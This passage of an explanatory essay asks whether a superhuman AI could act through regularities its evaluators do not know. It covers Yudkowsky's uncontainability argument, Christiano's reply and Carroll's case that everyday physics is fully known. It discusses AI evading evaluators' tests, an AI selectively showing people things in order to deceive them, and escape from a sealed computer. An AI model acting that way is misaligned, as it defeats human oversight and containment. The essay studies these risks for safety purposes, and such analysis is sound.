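# Could a superhuman AI act through scientific facts its human evaluators do not know?

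## What is the argument that an AI could act through facts we do not know?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, has argued that a sufficiently capable AI could act through facts that no human knows. The argument concerns superhuman systems, which are AIs that outperform the best human experts at a given task, including scientific research. It matters most to evaluators, the people who use tools to test an AI system and judge whether its actions or plans are safe. Evaluators write tests based on what they know. If a system could use a fact of physics, biology or engineering that they did not know, it might do something their tests do not cover, or propose a plan whose real effect no one reading it would see.

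Yudkowsky's standard illustration is the air conditioner. Someone in the tenth century, asked how people a thousand years later might cool their houses, would give sensible answers, such as building somewhere colder or diverting a stream through the living room, but would not think of an air conditioner. The exact blueprint would not help them much either. The machine compresses a gas, which heats it, lets that heat escape outdoors, and then lets the fluid expand, which makes it cold enough to draw heat out of the room. A reader who does not know how pressure affects temperature, and who has never heard of an electric motor, would see a closed loop of pipe with a pump in it and have no reason to expect cold air.

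Yudkowsky's Arbital entry *Cognitive uncontainability* distinguishes ordinary from strong uncontainability. In the ordinary case, an agent finds strategies we do not foresee. For example, people cannot predict the moves of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, because anyone who could would play as well as it does. In the strong case, the agent builds strategies from facts we lack. An evaluator who saw such a strategy in full would think it unlikely to work, but would think it likely to work if they also knew those facts.

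The claim is about judging a plan in advance, from the plan alone. The tenth-century reader sees the drawing, but nobody runs the machine or explains it. A householder who could switch it on would believe within minutes that it worked.

Whether an agent is strongly uncontainable also depends on the domain. No agent is strongly uncontainable at tic-tac-toe. Its nine squares, each empty or holding an X or an O, allow at most 3^9 = 19,683 arrangements. People can learn to play perfectly, and a superintelligence can do no better than draw against someone who does. Yudkowsky calls a domain "rich", relative to our intelligence, when its strategies are too many and too irregular for us to search out all the best ones, and when what we know of its workings does not let us easily put absolute limits on what can happen there. Tic-tac-toe meets neither condition. Abstract chess is too large to search,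 but it does not meet the second condition because its rules fix everything a move can do.

When a game runs on a physical computer, an AI may have options outside the game's rules. Yudkowsky imagines a tic-tac-toe program that switches its transistors to make a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the opponent in the face. The example is deliberately silly, but it explains why he ranks real-world tic-tac-toe as richer than abstract Go. He thinks almost all real-world problems are rich, or may be for all we know. To make "almost all" precise, he proposes assigning at least a one-in-three probability that any given superintelligence is uncontainable, in the ordinary sense, unless its options are as narrow as those of a machine that only reports whether statements are provable in standard set theory. He does not derive the one-in-three figure,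 so it is best taken as a rule of caution.

### The premises

Here, a regularity means any dependable pattern in how the world behaves, whether it is a basic law, a consequence of laws or a quirk of one kind of machine or organism. The argument has five premises.

1. Useful regularities remain unknown to people.
2. A superhuman system could find some of them before people do.
3. It could act on what it found.
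4. Evaluators who lack these facts would write tests, and review plans, in ways that miss the action.
5. Some of these actions would be irreversible.

If all five premises hold, a system could pass every test its evaluators wrote and still do irreparable harm. The premises don't imply that it would want to. Yudkowsky relies on two further theses for that claim: that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal ("orthogonality"), and that most goals give an agent reasons to gather resources and avoid shutdown ("instrumental convergence"). Someone who rejects those theses can accept all five premises without being alarmed.

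The premises appear in different parts of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 reasons for pessimism about artificial general intelligence (AGI) that Yudkowsky wrote in 2022. Item 30 comes closest to stating the fourth premise. It concerns "pivotal acts", his term for acts large enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. He writes that any such act people cannot already perform will "take advantage of the AGI figuring out things about the world we don't know". People will then be unable to work out everything the plan would do from their own knowledge.

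However, item 30, as Yudkowsky words it, requires only that the AI know that some sequence of actions leads to the desired result. A chess engine can find a winning line without discovering anything about physics. Item 30 could therefore hold even for a plan that used only published science, if the plan were intricate enough.

In item 36, Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that the plan exploits regularities its reader has never heard of. He returns to the example of the air conditioner, this time as people in the thirteenth century would see it, and applies the claim to human minds. He cites optical illusions, hypnosis, psychosis and afterimages as signs that we understand the brain poorly, and expects a superintelligence to defeat people by means they would not understand even after seeing them. Extending the claim to physics, biology or engineering requires separate evidence for each field.

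Several other items support the argument without needing any new science. According to item 28, a powerful AI searches through options that people never consider. According to item 29, an AI's outputs have their real consequences only after passing through the outside world, which people know only in part. Item 2 describes an AI that emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories and has an unwitting person mix the proteins that come back. Item 3 adds that people normally learn from failures but cannot learn from one that kills everyone.

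### Missing from the test, or seen and not recognised

Premise 4 covers two different failures, and discussions of the argument often run them together.

Imagine a tenth-century inspector who must certify that nobody can chill a certain sealed room. The inspector looks for ice, running water and draughts, finds none, and signs. This is a list-based test, which checks only for dangers somebody has already described, so the inspector never considers the compressor behind the wall. Such a test can fail without any scientific ignorance, since an inspector who understood compressors might still forget to look for one. It can also fail without a clever adversary. As Arbital points out, an AI that is less capable than people overall can still surprise them by searching where they find it hard to look, and most anecdotes about algorithms doing strange things fit that description. These anecdotes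 are good evidence that tests have gaps, but poor evidence that a machine will do science beyond us.

An obvious remedy is for the inspector to leave a bowl of warm water in the room and see how fast it cools. This effect-based test measures an outcome, whatever produced it, so the inspector must know to watch for cold but doesn't need to know how a compressor works.

In the other failure, the evaluator has the plan but misunderstands it. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen 2025) gives a historical case that comes close. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US naval academy in Annapolis, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would "never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives". His expertise was in chemical explosives, but the bomb drew its energy from splitting nuclei. The case is limited as evidence about facts no human knows, because the physicists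 on the project knew the relevant facts and could explain them. Still, a reviewer who makes Leahy's mistake and thinks a harmful plan will do nothing may well let it through.

Strong uncontainability, as defined, only means that the reviewer does not expect the plan to work, and a reviewer can refuse a plan that looks pointless. It is harder to catch a plan that has one purpose the reviewer understands and a second effect the reviewer does not. An example would be an air conditioner presented to people in the tenth century as a machine that makes a soothing hum. Refusing every plan with an unexplained part would stop this too, but it would also give up much of what people want a superhuman system for. This trade-off is behind item 30, where Yudkowsky says that an AI whose plans people can fully understand in advance must be much weaker than they are in that domain.

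Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, thinks this is far too pessimistic. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) argues that checking a solution is much easier than finding one in practically every field of research and development. Eight members of DeepMind's alignment team reviewed Yudkowsky's list in August 2022, in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. Items 28 and 36 were among those they agreed with most, while item 30 was among the most controversial. One member rejected item 30 for the same reason as Christiano, and another disliked the idea of a pivotal act. One member strongly agreed with item 29, and another suggested that evaluators might judge an AI's reasoning where they could not judge the consequences directly. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* traces nearly all of its author's differences with Christiano to how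 easy it is to check solutions.

The air conditioner example suggests why each side finds its view obvious. People in the tenth century could hardly check the design from a drawing, but they could easily check a working unit. Christiano appeals to experience in research and development, where people can usually build a prototype and watch it. His point is strong when evaluators can try a plan on a small scale and stop it if something goes wrong, but much weaker when the plan happens only once, at full scale. The argument therefore depends heavily on premise 5.

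In reply, Christiano accepts that there will be a first attempt that people must get right, but denies that they can learn nothing useful beforehand. Training rewards AI systems for impressive results, so a system that could develop molecular nanotechnology would have predecessors that had openly done something slightly less impressive. If he is right, people would learn of new regularities a few at a time, as successive systems revealed them. That weakens premise 2 but does not refute it, because the newest system may still know something important that its evaluators do not. Christiano also thinks it very unclear whether AIs will understand many things that people do not. They might know roughly what we know, slightly better, or understand less but think much faster.

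### What kind of fact?

The evidence relevant to premise 1 depends on which of three kinds of regularity is unknown. An unknown law is a basic force, particle or rule of physics that nobody has discovered. An unknown consequence follows from known laws, but nobody has worked it out or observed it. For example, there could be a molecule that blocks a well-studied protein but that no chemist has thought to make. An unknown property of a built thing is a physical behaviour of a particular device or product that its makers and users have not noticed, or have noticed but not taken seriously.

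Precision experiments in physics give strong evidence about whether unknown laws matter at everyday energies, but almost none about how many useful molecules remain to be found. For built things, the relevant evidence is the record of surprises in actual machines. The premise needs only one of these three kinds of unknown: a law, a consequence of known laws, or a property of something built. A common objection is that even a superintelligence cannot break the laws of physics. This is true, but an AI that used an unknown consequence of those laws or an unknown property of a chip would not break any. The online *Resources for Chapter 6* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, list this objection among the topics the book takes up.

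The air conditioner does not fit neatly into one of these classes. To people in the tenth century, the behaviour of compressed gas was a missing law. Physicists later derived it from the motion of molecules, so to someone who already knew the mechanics of molecules it would have been a consequence. We therefore cannot infer from the analogy what kind of surprise to expect now, when people know far more of the underlying physics.

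Yudkowsky lists considerations for and against strong uncontainability. One in favour is the richness of domains such as human psychology, which is complicated, with much of it unexplored, and has often been exploited in surprising ways. He also argues from history that people in the tenth century could not have contained people from the twentieth, although both were human, and he asks why we should suppose that ours is the first generation to know the true laws of the universe.

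That induction depends partly on how far reasoning alone can replace experiment. Yudkowsky mentions that we share our biology with people of the tenth century to strengthen the case, since a mind that really was superior ought to open up a wider gap. But if the brains were the same, something else made the difference, and the obvious candidate is a thousand years of instruments, measurements and failed attempts. An AI would need those, or a substitute for them, before it had the kind of advantage over us that we have over the tenth century.

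He argues against strong uncontainability by pointing to domains that we appear to know well. However clever an agent is, it should not be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. Chemical reactions rearrange electrons but do not change nuclei, and a lead nucleus has 82 protons while a gold nucleus has 79. This limit applies to any intelligence, but it rules out only the chemical method. Particle accelerators do turn lead into gold, a few nuclei at a time. An evaluator who relies on such a limit therefore has to be sure that it applies to every method the AI could use.

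Yudkowsky also offers the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations in such a large and old universe, as weak evidence against this possibility. If undiscovered physics allowed faster-than-light travel to places nobody had visited before, the absence of visitors would be even harder to explain. This evidence bears only on surprises large enough to be visible across interstellar distances, so it doesn't rule out smaller ones, such as a new way to make a memory chip misbehave. He leaves open how confident anyone could be, under the best conditions, of having contained an AI inside a sealed computer with no rich output channel, and asks whether the figure is nearer 20% or 80%.

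### Facts nobody has found and facts nobody could grasp

A good teacher could have explained to a tenth-century scholar in an afternoon how gases behave. Strong uncontainability is likewise defined by a strategy that stops looking hopeless once somebody supplies the background facts. Yudkowsky lists as an open question whether a superintelligence might also have powers that nobody could explain to us, even after we had watched them work, and compares our position to that of a chimpanzee in front of an air conditioner.

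*What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (Wolpert, 2022) is about that further question. David Wolpert, a theorist at the Santa Fe Institute, complains that earlier writers who called the universe stranger than we can imagine often meant only stranger than we can imagine so far. He also sets aside things we can conceive of but will never know, such as the number of cells in a particular dinosaur. He is interested in limits like those of the paramecium, a single-celled organism that has no answers about physical reality and cannot even conceive of a question. Wolpert asks whether there are mental tools as basic as the question, and as necessary for understanding the world, that human brains can never form.

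Wolpert suspects that there are. Brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection should have given us little more cognitive ability than a social omnivore needed on the savanna. All human mathematics also consists of finite strings of symbols from a finite alphabet, as human speech does, and he doubts that this form happens to match the deepest structure of reality.

Wolpert also offers a statistical argument. Every other species so far has been unable to grasp some part of the science we have. By Laplace's rule of succession, if all of n cases so far have had some feature, the probability that the next one has it is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is close to 1 when n is in the billions. The argument is crude, as Wolpert acknowledges, because the rule assumes that the next case resembles the earlier ones. Humans differ from every species in the sample in that we do science, as he argues elsewhere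 in the essay, and that difference bears directly on what we can grasp. His points about brains and symbols are more interesting, but they show only that a limit on human understanding is possible. His most practical suggestion for finding out is to ask our successors, including future AIs, which he expects within 50 to 100 years.

The five premises require only facts that people have not found, which is a weaker assumption. Unlike the chimpanzee, human evaluators could use an explanation of these facts. The system could tell them what it had discovered, and they could try to confirm it by experiment. But this depends on the system volunteering the right fact, because evaluators who have never heard of a regularity do not know to ask about it. Item 31 of MIRI's list warns that a strategically aware AI can choose what it shows people in order to deceive them.

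## Is the physics of everyday energies completely known?

An AI that had discovered a new force of nature could do things that its evaluators had no instruments to detect, such as sending a signal through a wall that stops every known kind of radiation. In *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, the physicist Sean Carroll (2021) argues that no undiscovered force matters at the energies of ordinary life. One level of reality supervenes on another if nothing can differ at the upper level without some difference at the lower. Carroll argues that everyday things such as tables, cells and computers supervene on the Core Theory, which joins general relativity for weak gravity to the Standard Model, the quantum theory of the known particles and of every known force except gravity. He does not discuss AI, but if he is right, premise 1 cannot rely on unknown physical laws,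 the kind of unknown that evaluators could do least about.

He argues that whatever the deepest laws turn out to be, they take the form of an effective field theory at low energies. The Core Theory has this form and fits every experiment so far in the everyday range. Any change to it would either alter how the known fields behave or add new fields. Changes to the known fields would be too small to matter at everyday energies. Experiments imply that any new field must have particles that are too heavy, too rare or too weakly interacting to affect everyday objects. He concludes that we have good reason to believe that the laws underlying everyday life are completely known.

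Carroll claims only that physicists know the rules at one level of description, within a limited range of conditions, and he offers good reasons for this rather than proof. He doesn't think physics is nearly finished, since dark matter, for one, is still unexplained. A final theory might not include fields at all. He also thinks that understanding particles helps little with psychology or economics.

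### How a theory can come with its own range

An engineer who designs a water pipe works with density and viscosity and ignores molecules. This is safe as long as the pipe is much wider than the gaps between molecules, so the engineer knows in advance where the method will fail. An effective field theory applies the same idea to quantum fields, whose vibrations we observe as particles. In quantum physics short distances correspond to high energies, so not knowing what happens at very small scales means not knowing what happens at very high energies. Using methods that Kenneth Wilson developed in the 1970s, physicists pick an energy Λ, the cutoff, and absorb everything above it into the coefficients of an equation for what happens below. For one simple field φ, the potential energy becomes

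V(φ) = ½m²φ² + c₃Λφ³ + c₄φ⁴ + (c₅/Λ)φ⁵ + (c₆/Λ²)φ⁶ + …

Here m is the mass of the field's particles, and the c's are plain numbers that physicists expect to be around 1. The series is infinite, but its later terms hardly matter at low energies. At energy E, the φ⁶ term is smaller than the φ⁴ term by a factor of roughly (E/Λ)².

Carroll puts the cutoff for the Core Theory at 10^11 electronvolts (eV) per particle. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN collides protons at 10^13 eV, but many constituents share that energy, so 10^11 eV is a fair figure for what experimenters have explored in single collisions. Measurements near that energy keep agreeing with the theory. The Higgs boson has a mass of about 1.25 × 10^11 eV, and the ATLAS Collaboration's *ATLAS completes its Run 2 portrait of the Higgs boson* combines 26 measurements of it. The measured number of Higgs bosons differs from the prediction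 by 1%, with an uncertainty of about 5%.

Everyday processes happen at far lower energies. What counts is the energy per particle, so even a speeding bullet is a gentle event.

| Process | Energy per particle or reaction (eV) |
|---|---|
| Motion of one proton in a speeding bullet | 0.01 |
| Bond between two carbon atoms | 3.6 |
| Binding of the electron in a hydrogen atom | 13.6 |
| Fusion of deuterium and tritium | 1.8 × 10^7 |
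| Carroll's generous limit for everyday life | 10^9 |
| Energy up to which experiments have tested the Core Theory | 10^11 |

At the energy of a carbon bond, (E/Λ)² is about 10^-21. Even at Carroll's limit of 10^9 eV, it is only 10^-4.

Older theories contained no such indication of where they would fail. As far as anyone could tell from Newton's law of gravity itself, it might have broken down for very weak forces, fast objects or antimatter. In fact, it fails where gravity is strong, which is why Mercury's orbit departs slightly from Newton's prediction.

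The guarantee assumes that the world obeys quantum mechanics and special relativity, that widely separated experiments are independent of each other, and that there are particle-like things at low energies. Steven Weinberg argued that any theory with these features will look like a quantum field theory at low energies, but he called this a "folk theorem" because nobody has proved it rigorously. In *What is Quantum Field Theory, and What Did We Think It Is?* he acknowledges a counterexample to the stronger claim that nature must be a field theory at all energies, but he still thinks the low-energy version, which is all Carroll needs, is very likely.

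A small (E/Λ)² does not always make an effect invisible. Beta decay, a common form of radioactivity, typically releases around 10^6 eV, yet it depends on the W boson, whose mass is about 8 × 10^10 eV. Physicists in the 1890s could see its effects on photographic plates because no stronger force causes the same change. A heavier, undiscovered particle might likewise cause some rare process that the known forces forbid. The heavier the particle, the rarer the process, so such a process could more plausibly be discovered than used in a device. Still, this possibility means that Carroll can't rely on the cutoff alone and also needs direct evidence about new particles.

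### Why a useful new particle should already have appeared

A new kind of particle might be all around us without our noticing, as neutrinos are. About ten trillion neutrinos cross each square centimetre near the Earth every second, and Carroll estimates that only about one interacts with the atoms of a given human body in a lifetime. A particle would have to interact far more strongly than neutrinos do to make a difference to a cell or a chip.

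If an unknown particle could affect electrons, collisions between electrons and positrons, their antiparticles, could produce it. Suppose that an unknown particle X affects electrons by exchanging another particle, Y, with them. Physicists draw this as a diagram in which an electron and an X come in, exchange a Y and go out again. Turned by ninety degrees, the same diagram shows an electron and a positron annihilating into a Y, which then becomes an X and an anti-X. Crossing symmetry, a property of quantum field theory, relates the probabilities of these two processes, so if the first can happen, the second can too.

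X might leave no track in the detector, but it would still have a measurable effect on the Z boson. The LHC's predecessor, the Large Electron-Positron Collider, produced Z bosons in great numbers. Every additional way for the Z to decay shortens its life, and a shorter life means a wider spread in the energies that physicists measure. From that spread they calculated that the Z decays into 2.9840 ± 0.0082 kinds of neutrino, or of anything that behaves like one. There are three known kinds, and a fourth would have moved the result by more than a hundred times its uncertainty. This rules out unknown particles lighter than about 4 × 10^10 eV that interact with ordinary matter at least as strongly as neutrinos do.

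This count could miss heavier particles, but they would have to be scarce, because otherwise they would outweigh the dark matter that astronomers infer from its gravity. If each particle had a mass of 10^11 eV, there could be about three per litre of space, whereas a litre of air holds more than 10^22 molecules.

*Feebly-Interacting Particle Searches* (Feng, 2026) sorts the particles that might exist by mass and interaction strength. Experimenters have already found the light particles that interact strongly, and they have no hope of detecting heavy ones that interact weakly. That leaves heavy particles with strong interactions, which need powerful colliders, and light particles with feeble interactions. Feng thinks the next breakthrough may well be a light, feebly interacting particle, and that small, quick and fairly cheap experiments could find it. So an AI might plausibly discover a new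 particle before people do, though it is much harder to see what it would do with one.

### The limits on a fifth force

An unknown field might also be too weak to show up in particle collisions but still add up to a noticeable force over a large amount of matter. Gravity behaves this way. Nobody has detected a single graviton, the particle that should carry gravity, but the combined pull of all the matter in the Earth holds us down.

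How far such a force reaches depends on the mass of its particle. The range in centimetres is about 2 × 10^-5 divided by the mass in electronvolts, so a force that reaches a tenth of a millimetre needs a particle of about 0.002 eV. Physicists look for such forces by measuring the pull between objects of different chemical composition, often with a torsion balance, in which test masses hang from a thin fibre that twists in response to tiny forces. Carroll summarises the limits:

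- At ranges of a millimetre or more, a new force must be less than a thousandth as strong as gravity.
- Beyond a tenth of a millimetre, it must be weaker than gravity.
- At a micrometre it could be a billion times stronger than gravity, but that is still only 10^-27 of the strength of electromagnetism.
- At the size of an atom, it must be less than a millionth as strong as electromagnetism.

These limits are loosest at the scale of atoms, where chemistry happens. But a millionth of the energy of a carbon bond is 3.6 × 10^-6 eV, several thousand times less than the thermal energy of molecules at room temperature. Any unknown force that reached from a chip to the other side of a wall would be less than a thousandth as strong as the chip's gravity.

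Carroll therefore expects new technology to keep coming from cleverer uses of known physics rather than from advances in fundamental physics, by which he means new particles, forces or basic dynamics. His reason is that the particles still to be found either need enormous accelerators to produce and then decay almost at once, or hardly interact with anything. He says the last advance in fundamental physics that anyone put to practical use was arguably the discovery of the pion in 1947. Physicians later tried pion beams against tumours. Engineers have since found cleverer ways to use what physicists already knew, and he counts quantum computing among these.

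Neutrinos barely interact with matter, but people have used them to communicate. In 2012 physicists at Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory, used a neutrino beam to send a word through 240 metres of rock. The message travelled at about a tenth of a bit per second, and the experiment needed a large accelerator to send it and a detector weighing many tonnes to receive it. A superhuman system might do better, but it would need hardware that its evaluators could hardly miss.

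### The anomalies of 2025 and 2026

If Carroll were wrong, the first sign would probably be an experiment at modest energies that disagreed with the Core Theory. For twenty years the best candidate came from the muon, a heavier, short-lived relative of the electron. A muon behaves like a tiny magnet, and its spin wobbles in a magnetic field at a rate that depends on a number called g, which is exactly 2 in the simplest theory. Particles that briefly appear around the muon shift g slightly, and unknown particles would shift it too, so physicists compare the measured value of (g − 2)/2 with the calculated one. An experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory found a gap between the two that grew, as the calculations improved, to about 3.5 standard deviations, meaning 3.5 times the combined uncertainty of the measurement and the calculation.

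The gap between the measured and predicted values of the muon's anomalous magnetic moment has closed. In *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment*, Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2026) give a world average of 0.001165920715, accurate to 124 parts per billion, and call it fully compatible with the current prediction. In *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon*, Hertzog and Hoferichter (2025) put the difference between experiment and theory at (38 ± 63) × 10^-11.

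The prediction changed, while the measurement stayed almost the same. The difficult part of the calculation is the effect of quarks, which theorists used to infer from experiments that collide electrons with positrons. They now calculate it directly from the theory of the strong nuclear force, by simulating that force on a grid of points. The two methods disagree. *Lattice determination of the higher-order hadronic vacuum polarization contribution to the muon* (Beltran, Conigli and colleagues, 2026) calculates one of the smaller quark effects and gets a result that differs by 4.6 standard deviations from the value based on the older collision data. A newer collision experiment, CMD-3, also disagrees with the earlier ones. The most likely cause is therefore a problem in the old data or their analysis, but until physicists find it, the agreement between theory and experiment is less secure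 than it appears from the headline numbers.

The strangest unresolved anomaly is X17. In 2015 a group at ATOMKI, a nuclear physics institute in Hungary, studied excited beryllium nuclei that release energy as pairs of electrons and positrons. More pairs than expected separated at about 140 degrees, as if the nucleus had first emitted an unknown particle with a mass of 17 million eV. In 2019 the group found a similar excess in helium at about 115 degrees. The different angle supports the particle explanation, since the same particle should produce a different angle in a different nucleus. Each excess was significant at about seven standard deviations, which rules out chance but not a mistake in the experiment or the nuclear theory.

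Other laboratories have not settled the matter:

- According to *Where to find X(17)?* (2026), the VNU-UoS experiment reproduced the beryllium result at more than four standard deviations. The same paper lists explanations that rely on nuclear effects or on unusual states of quarks and need no new force.
- MEG II, another experiment, saw no significant signal, although *Constraints on a Light Leptophilic Scalar from Dark-Sector Couplings* (2026) notes that its result is still within 1.5 standard deviations of ATOMKI's.
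- PADME, an Italian experiment that fires positrons at a target, found an excess of about two standard deviations at the right mass, as Feng reports. That is weak evidence, and PADME's next run should test it.

X17 would lie well inside Carroll's everyday range, so its discovery would count against the phrase "completely known". It would count less against his argument, which allows for new particles that are short-lived or weakly interacting. By the formula above, a force carried by X17 would reach about 10^-14 metres, roughly the width of a large nucleus and a ten-thousandth the width of an atom, so it would not change chemistry or electronics.

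Physicists also search for new forces inside atoms by comparing isotopes, which are versions of an element with different numbers of neutrons. Swapping one isotope for another slightly shifts the colours of light that the atom absorbs. For a given spectral line i, the shift is approximately

shift_i = K_i μ + F_i δr² + α X_i h

The first term comes from the change in the nucleus's mass (μ is the difference in inverse mass) and the second from the change in its size (δr² is the difference in its mean squared radius). The third would come from an unknown force of strength α between electrons and neutrons, where h is the difference in neutron number. K_i, F_i and X_i depend only on the spectral line. A physicist can divide the shifts by μ, combine two spectral lines to eliminate the size of the nucleus, and plot one set of shifts against the other. If α is zero, the points on this graph, called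 a King plot, should fall on a straight line. A new force would bend that line.

In ytterbium, the points do depart from the expected pattern. *Precision Isotope-Shift Measurement of the 1S0 ↔ 3P2 Transition* (2026) cites a departure of 85 standard deviations in a three-dimensional version of the plot. But ordinary nuclear physics can bend the line too, because electrons slightly distort the nucleus, as *Isotope shift spectroscopy in mercury vapors* (2025) points out. *Comprehensive Inclusion of Higher-order Ca+ Isotope Shifts in the King's Plot* (2025) tightened the limit on the new force about tenfold by including small corrections for ordinary effects that earlier work on calcium had left out.

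Measurements of the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, also disagree. Hertzog and Hoferichter report that measurements with caesium and rubidium atoms differ by 5.5 standard deviations. The difference is highly statistically significant, but at about one part in a billion it is far too small to build anything with.

### Has every age thought its physics complete?

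In 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson said that physicists had probably established most of the great underlying principles, and that future discoveries would lie in the sixth decimal place. Within eleven years, physicists had discovered radioactivity and introduced the quantum and special relativity. Philipp von Jolly had told the young Max Planck much the same as Michelson in the 1870s, when he advised him against studying physics. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow objects to Carroll on these grounds in a blog post, *Physics of Everday Life* (2019), writing that the ancient Greeks probably thought they understood everyday physics, and so did physicists after Newton. Yudkowsky makes a similar objection when he asks why ours should be the first generation to know the true laws.

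In *Seriously, The Laws Underlying The Physics of Everyday Life*, Carroll replies that a century earlier anyone could have refuted the claim by pointing to something ordinary. The physics of 1900 could not explain why the Sun shines or why tables are solid. He invites critics to name one everyday phenomenon that conflicts with the known laws today, and says there is none.

Science 2.0's *why physicists are smug* gives a good reason to doubt that the physics of everyday energies is completely known. Nineteenth-century physicists took the solidity of tables for granted, and only the discovery of the atom's structure showed that it needed explaining. We may be taking something equally strange for granted now. The post suggests the direction of time, which Carroll himself traces to unexplained conditions at the Big Bang.

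The answer works better for tables than for the Sun. In the 1860s William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated that the Sun had probably been shining for less than 100 million years, because he knew of no fuel that could last longer. Geologists and Darwin needed more time than that, so the conflict was visible decades before anyone knew about nuclear fusion. Physicists know of no such conflict at everyday energies today. A better reply to the historical objection is that an effective field theory indicates where it will fail, which Michelson's physics did not. The argument that earlier physicists were just as confident therefore carries less weight here than it usually does.

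Fortnow's hardest example to answer is satellite navigation, which depends on relativity. The correction to the satellites' clocks is less than one part in a billion, far too small for anyone in 1900 to notice, but without it a receiver's position would drift by kilometres a day. Effects that look negligible can become essential once devices are precise enough. Frank Wilczek, who named the Core Theory, partly answers this in *Physics in 100 Years* (2015), where he argues that physicists have tested the theory's equations far more accurately, and in far more extreme conditions, than chemistry, biology or engineering require. An AI might still exploit an effect in the twelfth decimal place, but it would first have to build much better instruments.

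Yudkowsky counts the Fermi paradox as weak evidence against spectacular new physics, and this evidence does not depend on human experiments. The absence of alien visitors tells us less if it is likely that no other civilization ever arose within reach, because we would then see no visitors whatever the laws of physics were. The absence counts more against faster-than-light travel than against more modest new physics, because faster-than-light travel would greatly enlarge the region from which visitors could come.

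### Could larger things obey laws of their own?

Some physicists and philosophers reject the account of levels that the argument assumes. The physicist Barbara Drossel argues in *Strong emergence in condensed matter physics* (2019) that a particle's surroundings, such as the crystal it sits in, affect it in ways that no purely microscopic theory can capture. She considers the belief that microscopic laws determine everything to be a metaphysical commitment with little empirical support. George Ellis argues in *The Causal Closure of Physics in Real World Contexts* (2020) that each level has its own effective theory and that these theories are all equally valid accounts of causes.

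Ellis's point about equal validity need not conflict with Carroll's view, since a theory of traffic can be true without changing how electrons behave. Drossel's view directly challenges Carroll's because it implies that the microscopic equations are incomplete inside ordinary materials. Defenders of such views often appeal to the physicist Philip Anderson, who wrote that people who know the simple laws cannot necessarily reconstruct the universe from them. But as *On the Topic of Emergence from an Effective Field Theory Perspective* (2019) points out, Anderson fully accepted that everything reduces to those laws. He doubted only that anyone could carry out the derivation in practice.

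Living things are the hardest case to check. A commenter on Carroll's blog post *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Knowledge* imagines physicists who know chemistry but not quantum mechanics. They study photosynthesis, fail to explain it fully and blame its complexity, so they never suspect that a law is missing. The physicist Don Page writes in *Possible Superluminal Propagation inside Conscious Beings* (2020) that there is virtually no direct evidence on whether the Core Theory fully describes conscious beings.

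The evidence that no unknown force acts in living cells is indirect but strong. Cells contain the same electrons and nuclei as rocks, and a new force on those particles should show up when physicists study them outside cells. Such studies could miss a force that depends on how the particles are arranged, so that it appears in a brain but not in a melon. Carroll lists this among the loopholes in his argument and says that, as far as he knows, nobody has investigated it carefully. He also lists the possibilities that the outcomes of quantum measurements might follow some hidden pattern where physicists see only chance, and that the world might not be entirely physical. All three would overturn very well-tested physics, and none has experimental support.

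The dispute over emergence matters less to evaluators than it seems to. They will have to learn how a new material behaves by experiment, whether deriving its behaviour from particle physics is impossible in principle or only in practice.

### What an AI loses and what it keeps

If Carroll is right, evaluators who seal a computer in a room can treat the list of known forces as complete. The machine can affect the outside through electromagnetism, which accounts for light, radio, heat, sound and the current in its power cable. Its gravity is far too weak to use, and it cannot practically produce a beam of neutrinos. It also cannot transmit through a fifth force. Someone in the tenth century who tried to seal a room against us could not have listed the forces to guard against.

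The argument puts no comparable limit on what an AI could do with electromagnetism. Carroll compares knowing the laws to knowing the rules of chess, which does not make anyone a grandmaster, and he lists high-temperature superconductivity and the cure for cancer among the things physicists do not understand. Things that obey known laws can still be dangerous. Splitting a uranium nucleus releases about 2 × 10^8 eV, so the atomic bomb, which Admiral Leahy expected to fail, falls within Carroll's everyday range, as does every virus, nerve agent and computer chip.

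## If the laws are known, what is left to discover?

In 1929, the physicist Paul Dirac wrote that the laws behind a large part of physics and the whole of chemistry were completely known, but that the exact equations were much too complicated to solve. If Carroll is right that the Core Theory covers everyday life, premise 1 must depend on unknown consequences of known laws and on unknown properties of built things. The difficulty Dirac described is the main reason to expect that many of these consequences are still unknown.

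The equation itself is short:

iħ ∂Ψ/∂t = HΨ

Ψ, the wave function, describes the state of all the particles together, and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. H adds up the kinetic energy of every electron and nucleus and the energy of the electric attraction or repulsion between every pair of them. The only other inputs are the particles' charges and masses. In *The Theory of Everything* (2000), the physicists Laughlin and Pines call this equation a theory of everything for the human world, including air, water, rocks, fire and people. Physicists have solved it accurately for single atoms and small molecules, and the answers match experiment in minute detail, but nobody can do this for more than about ten particles.

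### Why nobody can just solve it

Describing n ordinary switches takes n entries, one for each switch. A group of quantum particles, each with two possible states (up and down), can be in many arrangements at once, in different proportions, so an exact description needs a number for every possible arrangement. Three particles have eight arrangements, and n particles have 2^n. For 50 particles, that is about 10^15 numbers, which would fill about 18 million gigabytes of memory. For 300 particles, it is about 2 × 10^90, more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

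Preskill (2018), in *Quantum Computing in the NISQ era and beyond*, estimated that the best supercomputers could simulate at most about 50 of these two-state particles by brute force. Each extra particle doubles the memory required, so a machine with a million times as much memory could handle only 20 more.

Real electrons are harder still, because each can be anywhere in a region of space. The physicist Kohn (1999), in *Electronic structure of matter*, his Nobel lecture, estimates how fast the difficulty grows. The hydrogen molecule has two electrons. In 1933 Hubert James and Albert Coolidge calculated its binding energy with a wave function that had 13 adjustable numbers, and got 4.70 eV, against a measured 4.75. In general, if each coordinate needs p adjustable numbers, then N electrons with three coordinates each need

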